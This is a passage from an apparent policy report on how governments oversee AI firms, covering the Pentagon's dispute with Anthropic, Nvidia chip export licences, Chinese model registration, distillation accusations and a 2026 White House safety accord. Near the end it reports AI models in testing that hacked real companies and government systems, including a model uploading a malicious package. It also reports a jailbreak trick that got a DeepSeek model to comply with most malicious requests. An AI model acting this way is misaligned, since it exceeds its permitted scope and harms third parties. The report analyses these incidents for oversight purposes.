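The department appeals to democracy, arguing that voters choose the president and Congress, not the head of an AI company, and that the law already limits surveillance and the use of force. It also argues that a supplier that adds its own limits makes soldiers worry about a contract as well as the law. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

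Anthropic argues that "lawful" can be a weak limit when a technology is new. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive on human judgement in the use of force. Agencies can buy data on Americans' movements and habits. Human analysts could never read all of it, but an AI model could assemble it into profiles of millions of people. The firm that trains a model also knows a good deal about how it fails, and a responsible manufacturer would not sell a product for a job it considers unsafe.

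The democratic argument is a convincing reason for the department to buy from someone else. It would be a stronger objection to Anthropic's terms if every capable supplier insisted on them, because private companies would then be setting military policy in practice. Anthropic did not have that power, since OpenAI, Google and xAI were available. The argument also does not justify treating an openly stated contract term as a security threat. Congress, which is also elected, put conditions on the power to designate suppliers, and Lin found that Hegseth had not met some of them.

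Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because a private contract is a poor substitute for a law on surveillance. It covers only one supplier's product, and only until the customer switches suppliers. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company thought dangerous, but it could not stop the department from pursuing them with a different model.

### Why other cooperation continued

Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute. On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, it also joined the White House accord on outside auditors.

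The dispute was over how the government could use Claude, and Anthropic's two limits did not stop the company from letting officials test its models. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which was not involved in the contract talks. Lin's injunction helped by suspending the wider ban within a month, although several agencies, including the Treasury, had already stopped using Claude.

Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, gave both sides a further reason to keep talking, since a government that needs a firm's technology cannot easily break with it completely. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's hacking abilities before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Amodei held talks at the White House on 17 April that Anthropic called productive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National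 Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. One part of the department was therefore apparently adopting Mythos while others were removing Anthropic's older models.

Anthropic had lost a customer but still needed the government's goodwill. In June it had to reach an agreement with the administration before it could release Fable and Mythos again. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September to keep new models from British testers, neither firm objected. The February dispute may have made them more careful about refusing, though both already had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

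## Advanced chips and export licences: Nvidia and the US government

The Defense Department pressured Anthropic mainly as a customer, whereas the US government has power over Nvidia because it decides whether the company may sell its chips abroad. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the world's AI chips. Since 2022 the government has required an export licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump offered licences in return for a share of the sales revenue.

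Nvidia supplies AI developers, so checks on its chips are only an indirect form of oversight. A government can use these checks to find out who has the computing power to build a frontier model, but not what the model can do.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI processor market vary, partly because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, but most are well above half. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

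Some AI developers also rely on Nvidia's financial backing. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in payments for a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will have a 20-year lease on data centres filled with Nvidia's hardware.

The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, according to the White House's January 2026 proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. The United States, the EU and China are all spending heavily on domestic factories. The EU set out in 2023 to mobilise €43 billion in public and private money, and China opened a third state chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025. Even so, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and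 Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from early 2026, describes a supply chain still concentrated mainly in Asia.

### From a ban to a share of revenue

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. The bureau tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20.

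In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

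On 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

The administration reversed course that summer. In August it granted licences, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The deal produced little because Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licences, of which the government's share would have been $9 million.

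On 8 December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra describes. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance on the measure that American export rules use. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would consider applications case by case if the exporter met several conditions:

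- Sales to China do not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- China receives no more than half as much of a chip, measured by processing performance, as American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory confirms the performance of every shipment, though it may test only a sample.
- The chips are not for military use, and the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips secure.
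- The exporter lists any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.

The 25% fee became an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China, and it pays the tariff when they enter.

Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026, but sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue between May and July. They rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not say why or for how long.

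### What a licence is worth

In the bargaining model, an export licence is one of the favours that can persuade a firm to accept oversight. Its value to Nvidia depends on what the company could otherwise do with the chips.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese customer for 100 and spends 25 making it. That matches its overall gross margin of about 75%, though its margin on an H200 may differ. With no government share, Nvidia gains 75. A 15% share leaves it 60, and a 25% share leaves it 50. This assumes the tariff applies to the full sale price and Nvidia can't charge more to cover it. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

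The gain changes if Nvidia has already made the chip, or if it has another buyer:

| Nvidia's situation | No government share | 15% share | 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes the chip for this sale | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| It has already paid for the chip and has no other buyer | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| It has already paid for the chip, and another customer would pay 90 | 10 | −5 | −15 |

After the H20 ban, Nvidia was close to the situation in the second row. It had a large stock of chips designed for China and few other customers for them, so the ban made a licence more valuable. The third row shows how strong demand elsewhere can make a licence worthless. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill in 2026, but mostly for newer chips than the H200, so it is unclear how close it came to this situation.

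Taking money also limits what else a government can demand. In the first row, Nvidia would accept conditions costing up to 75 if it paid no share, but only up to 50 after paying 25%. Laboratory tests and customer checks probably cost much less than that, so the government could ask for both money and oversight. If it wanted more expensive conditions, it might have to choose between those and the money.

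### Pressure from Nvidia and from China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied the US government against export bans, arguing that they would hand the Chinese market to competitors. In April 2026 he said that conceding that market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The January rule followed months of his lobbying, though Trump also wanted better relations with China and may have agreed to the sales anyway.

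The Chinese government could stop chip sales just as effectively. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The same thing happened with the H200. On the day the new rule appeared, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that the White House adviser David Sacks had said China was rejecting the chip. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports.

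AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would cover only 96,000 chips at an illustrative price of $25,000 each. Most of the chips may have come from earlier or unlicensed sales, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as revenue.

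A Chinese veto makes an American licence less useful as leverage. If Nvidia expected Beijing to admit only one chip in ten, the average gain from a licence in the first row would fall from 50 to 5 per chip, assuming Nvidia made only the chips it could deliver. Nvidia also depended less on China than before. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue in that quarter, compared with about 10% for the H20 in early 2025. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that the company's next forecast included no data-centre revenue from China.

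### Should a government sell export licences?

The 15% deal raised two legal problems. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for processing licence applications. The White House said in August 2025 that officials were still working out whether and how the arrangement could be legal. Nvidia could not sell the chips without a licence, which makes it much harder to argue that the payment was voluntary and therefore neither a tax nor a fee.

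The 25% tariff has a firmer legal basis because it applies to imports, but its design resembles an export charge. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that it covers chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim tariffs on goods they later export, but the White House ruled out such refunds here. The proclamation's stated aims include encouraging American chip production, yet it exempts imports for American data centres, which a protective tariff would normally discourage. A court might therefore treat the tariff as an export charge. Someone would first have to bring a suitable case, and Nvidia has little reason to sue a government whose licences it wants.

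Critics in Congress also objected on security grounds. Charging for an export licence does not make it safer to sell China a chip that would help its armed forces, and there is no security reason to withhold a harmless chip. A government that earns money from licences also has a reason to grant more of them.

The administration answered that the sales would help American industry. Trump said the policy would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips stay dependent on American technology, while China's own chipmakers lose customers.

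Beijing gave this argument some support when it held back chips that Chinese companies wanted, apparently because it feared that imports would slow its own industry. But the argument is a weak basis for policy, since the United States cannot keep China dependent on chips that China refuses to admit. Nor does any of this answer the objection to charging for the licence, because if the sales serve American interests, they would do so without a payment.

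### Tracking chips and checking customers

The H200 terms of January 2026 combine a payment with some oversight. The 25% tariff, which Trump imposed in a separate proclamation, only gives the government a share of the proceeds. The bureau's rule requires the customer checks and the list of remote users, which give officials information they might not otherwise have. It also bars companies that rent out the chips from passing model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user unless the bureau agrees.

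The rule requires the laboratory test to confirm only performance figures such as processing speed and memory bandwidth, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the test would verify a chip's "performance and security". The test stops an exporter from disguising a more powerful chip as an H200, but it does not show who will use the chip.

Location checks could help enforce export controls after a sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem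 farther away than it is, but not closer.

Nvidia has strongly opposed building remote "kill switches" or secret access into its chips, saying hackers could exploit them. A location check needs neither, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could report a chip's location. A compulsory version would be harder for Nvidia, because Chinese officials had cited tracking when they questioned the security of the H20. A feature that reassures Washington can therefore lose Nvidia customers in China. In November 2026 the Senate was still considering bills on chip tracking, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

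A chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because a Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. The bureau tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

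The November rule also adds licence requirements for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres, chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns them. At the same time, the bureau formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Together, these changes produce more information about who uses American chips but leave no general export control on the models themselves.

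### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department is criminally investigating it over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

The Commerce and Justice departments said they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records on Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents then inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police. This joint inspection is the kind of help between states that GO-Science had in mind, since American officials could not easily have checked those sites without Singapore.

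Better relations with China may have had the opposite effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump guessed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reported, but the departments stress that the investigation had started in 2024. Good relations did not prevent the November rule, which Commerce released on the day Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

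Nvidia responded to the pressure by creating a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its compliance teams now report directly, according to Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. The committee could make Nvidia a more reliable partner in tracking chips, but its members answer to shareholders, not to the government.

### The government's stake in Intel

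The US government has also become part-owner of Intel, a chipmaker that runs its own factories in the United States and had fallen far behind TSMC. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money that earlier programmes had set aside for Intel. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links to China. Trump praised Tan after they met, and the deal followed.

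The government's stake in Intel gives it a share in the company's success but little extra oversight. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received the right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its factories, which discourages a sale. None of these terms gives officials information about the AI systems that run on Intel's chips.

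Owning part of Intel may even make the government less willing to regulate it. Intel earned 29% of its revenue in China in 2024, so restricting those sales would reduce the value of the government's own shares. The government also has a political reason to hold back, since an administration that publicly rescued Intel would not want to be blamed for its decline. The political reason is probably stronger than the financial one, because the stake is small beside the federal budget.

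### Would factories at home give governments more control?

Because a domestic factory comes under domestic law, a government can inspect it, require every chip to include a location check before it leaves, or direct its output to the armed forces in an emergency. Domestic production would also make the government less vulnerable to an earthquake or a war that stopped production in Taiwan. Trump's January proclamation proposes broader chip tariffs later, with lower rates as another favour to companies that invest in American production.

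Moving production to Arizona would add less to the US government's legal power than it might seem, because American export law already covers many foreign-made chips if their production relies on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this worldwide reach for advanced chips. Nvidia needed American permission to sell the H200 to China even though TSMC made it in Taiwan. Production in Arizona would still make the export rules easier to enforce.

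Domestic factories also give companies influence. A firm that employs thousands of voters can threaten to cancel an expansion, and a government that has spent billions on a plant will want it to keep running. Domestic production could therefore increase the pressure to approve exports even as it improves the government's ability to block them.

American export licences for advanced chips matter to China only while Chinese firms cannot make or buy chips that are nearly as good. If China's investments in chip factories succeed, the United States will lose much of the leverage these licences provide, however many factories it has at home.

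GO-Science treats global supply chains as a support for cooperation, but the H200 shows that governments have the most leverage when trade continues and one country can still interrupt it. The United States can license the chip because an American company designs it, a Taiwanese company makes it and Chinese firms want it. Nobody would need a licence if the market were completely open, or if each country used only its own chips.

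That leverage has so far done little to open AI developers to outside scrutiny. The January and November rules control where chips go and who may use them, but they do not require OpenAI or Anthropic to let anyone test a model. A government could make chip access conditional on such tests, and domestic factories might make that condition easier to enforce. The developers would probably resist it as a form of licensing, which Trump expressly declined to authorise in his June 2026 order on frontier models.

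## AI firms and the state in China

China already has something close to the licensing that President Trump's June order ruled out for the United States. Companies must register a chatbot or image generator with the government before offering it to the Chinese public, so officials can delay or stop a release. CAISI, the American testing centre, has no such power. But Chinese officials mainly check what a chatbot writes about politics and other sensitive subjects, whereas CAISI tests whether AI models can help people with weapons or hacking.

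### What registration tests

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with six other agencies in July 2023. *AI Safety in China*, a review by the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and likens the process to a licensing regime.

A technical standard from February 2024 gives an idea of the tests. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires firms to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The last rule stops a firm from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

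Registration can be slow. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others. An employee of another AI company, in Hangzhou, told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

The rules don't apply to research, or to services that a firm doesn't offer to the public in China. A firm can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without registering anything. A model can also pass the content tests and still be dangerous in other ways. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That gap is large, even allowing for CAISI's mandate to look for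 faults in Chinese AI and its use of downloaded models, which lack the filters that DeepSeek may add to its public service.

Chinese researchers do study these dangers. Concordia AI's database contains more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions have published tests for frontier models. The results may inform officials, but a firm doesn't need to score well on the tests to register.

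### Labels, promises and frameworks

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that online platforms can detect. The labels help people spot fakes, but officials can learn almost nothing from them about the model that made the content.

Chinese firms have made voluntary promises too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers of the 2024 Seoul commitments approached several of them before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. In December 2024, 17 firms signed a similar list in China, drawn up by an industry alliance under CAICT, an industry ministry think tank. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among them. In China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the firms promise to set up safety teams,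 test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and invest in safety research.

In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories described how they had carried out these promises. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than an outside score like the one Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded DeepSeek and Zhipu that month and gave both failing grades. It used its own criteria rather than the alliance's, and acknowledged that they reward self-governance and public disclosure, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture.

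Newer Chinese documents cover frontier risks more fully. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing them. That September, the national standards committee for cybersecurity revised its own framework, which covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control. Neither framework binds companies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better assessment of AI risks but leaves the details to later rules. The regulator has also drafted rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, under which large services would need a safety assessment.

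| Instrument | What it provides | Depth of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, 2023 | Officials can keep a service from the public | Step 4, mainly over content |
| Industry alliance commitments, 2024 | Promises on testing, staff and transparency | Step 1, or step 2 where a firm has reported on them |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marks on AI-generated content | Step 2, in a very limited form |
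| Shanghai framework, 2025 | A published method for managing frontier risks | Step 2, for the laboratory itself |
| Standards committee's framework, 2025 | Official guidance | None until a firm adopts it |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, 2026 | A general call for risk assessment | None until detailed rules follow |

Registration ranks above CAISI's tests because the scale measures how much power an outsider has, regardless of what the outsider is looking for. A step 3 test by specialists may be more useful to a government worried about biological weapons than a step 4 check for forbidden opinions.

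Outsiders see little of how the Chinese system works. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, but not their test results, the applications it rejected or the changes it demanded. It is also unclear whether officials ever examine a model with its protections removed, as American and British testers do. Many Chinese firms let anyone download their models, so foreign researchers may know more about how a DeepSeek model behaves than about what DeepSeek tells the Chinese government.

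### Are the leading firms public-private partnerships?

GO-Science describes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as effectively public-private partnerships. The Chinese state does help its AI industry. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Several cities give smaller firms vouchers for computing power. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

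The state can also influence companies from the inside. Chinese law requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party branches among their staff. State bodies own 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and hold a seat on its board, and a fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba media business in 2023. These stakes give officials a say over news and video, but it is much less clear that they give officials influence over the teams that build AI models.

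DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Moonshot's largest known backer in 2024 was Alibaba, which held about 36%. Alibaba is a private company that has clashed with the state. Regulators stopped the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market power. Zhipu fits the description of a state-backed firm better than these three, since it raised more than a billion yuan from city-owned investors in early 2025.

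Chips have also caused friction. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, according to the Financial Times. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. Beijing later held back Nvidia chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy. The government put its own chip industry ahead of the companies' AI products, which a partner would not normally do.

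Firms can also win concessions. The draft of the 2023 rules would have required training data to be truthful and accurate. The final version requires firms only to take steps to improve the data's quality, and it adds the exemption for research.

"Partnership" therefore suggests more shared ownership and agreement than the evidence supports, at least for these three. The Chinese government can get its way on subjects it cares about, and a Chinese firm has no independent court or opposition party to turn to, unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department. In the bargaining model, refusal almost certainly leads to a binding order, so a Chinese firm's consent is very weak evidence of its motives.

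### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly use their own large models to train cheaper ones this way. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. In April 2026, a White House memo accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026).

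On 8 September three US security agencies named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses them of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly used resellers to get around regional bans and shared premium subscriptions among their developers. The agencies think this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns, and it doesn't make the firms partners of the state.

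China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. These remarks answer the charge that distillation is wrong in itself, but not the charge of getting around access restrictions.

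The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the six firms' AI development. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

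Token counts alone don't show how much Chinese models gained from American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion from American models would make up less than 0.1% of the total. But developers teach skills such as reasoning and coding in a later stage that needs far less data. According to Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese firms could do for their own systems. DeepSeek has denied that its R1 model learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that the web pages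 it trained on might contain text from other models.

Another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

The dispute has given American firms a reason to work more closely with their government. The agencies advise them to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to users suspected of distilling their models, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud companies. This cooperation concerns security more than oversight, since the firms would mostly be sharing information about their attackers.

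### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May to hold talks on AI. At the first discussions, in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

Later that month, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the Trump administration's first formal AI dialogue with China, to take place before Xi's visit. Days before Xi arrived in Washington, negotiators discussed both AI and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

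At the September summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's text kept "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

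Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

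None of these agreements requires anything of firms, so they offer little support for GO-Science's idea that agreement among states encourages firms to cooperate. The incident channel could eventually provide some support. A government can only warn another about an accident it knows about, and the United States has had no general federal requirement for AI firms to report incidents. California requires reports, but they go to state officials. The emergency channel would work much better if firms told the federal government about incidents within hours, so the federal government now has a diplomatic reason to ask for faster reports.

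### Would oversight let China win?

Chinese AI firms are subject to government oversight. One Hangzhou company waited months for approval, a longer delay than OpenAI faced with GPT-5.6. American opponents of regulation are therefore wrong about China when they argue, as they often do, that US firms cannot accept oversight because their Chinese rivals face none.

Chinese firms do seem to face little oversight of the dangers that worry American officials, such as hacking and biological weapons, judging by what the registration tests cover. This supports a more careful version of the argument, but it doesn't show that any oversight would seriously harm American firms. As with the state laws, the effect depends on the measure. Only something like a licence required for every release, with no deadline for granting it, could seriously harm a firm whose closest rival is a few months behind.

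Bessent makes a stronger case than most. He argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. If he is right, slowing American firms down would make everyone less safe. But some oversight protects the lead. Rules on guarding model weights make theft harder, and limiting a new model to trusted partners delays others from training their own models on its outputs.

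The American government's account of distillation also weakens the argument. If Chinese firms have caught up mainly by copying American models, delaying the next American model would slow them too, by leaving them nothing new to copy. They might narrow the gap during the delay but could not easily overtake. If distillation is only one factor among several, as those who defended Chinese developers say, Chinese firms could keep advancing on their own, and a long American delay would be riskier. Anyone who cites the race as a reason to avoid oversight therefore has to play down distillation, the charge Washington has pressed hardest.

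China could also narrow the difference between its rules and America's. Beijing already decides which AI services may open to the public, so it could add tests for hacking and weapons to registration without building a new system. American firms would then find it much harder to argue that their Chinese rivals escape such tests.

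## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six American firms promised to set up internal controls for their frontier models and to have outsiders check them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

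The administration still opposed regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But AI models had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Safety promises let the White House respond without a new law.

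### Tests that reached real systems

The alarm began with the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported accidents of their own.

Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its Claude models that they were attacking a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so the targets were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

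CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tried to hack an Education Department website.

These accidents happened while firms were testing their models, so a government test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. Preventing them depends on ordinary precautions inside the firm, such as checking that a test network is cut off from the internet. A second team could catch that kind of mistake fairly easily, but training a model to stop when it sees signs that a target is real is harder.

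On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

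### Calls to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Other developers joined his call for a slowdown, including several that later attended the White House meeting. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reported that some researchers had resigned over safety and that prominent industry figures wanted stronger government oversight.

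If a firm that believes development is too fast slowed only its own work, its rivals would overtake it and the danger would remain. A rule that slowed every leading firm would avoid this problem. It would also benefit a firm that was already ahead, because the others would find it harder to catch up. Amodei's position is consistent with both wanting to reduce the danger and wanting to protect a lead.

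Anthropic, however, had a large financial incentive to continue. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than Amodei's public campaign.

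### Bills that went nowhere

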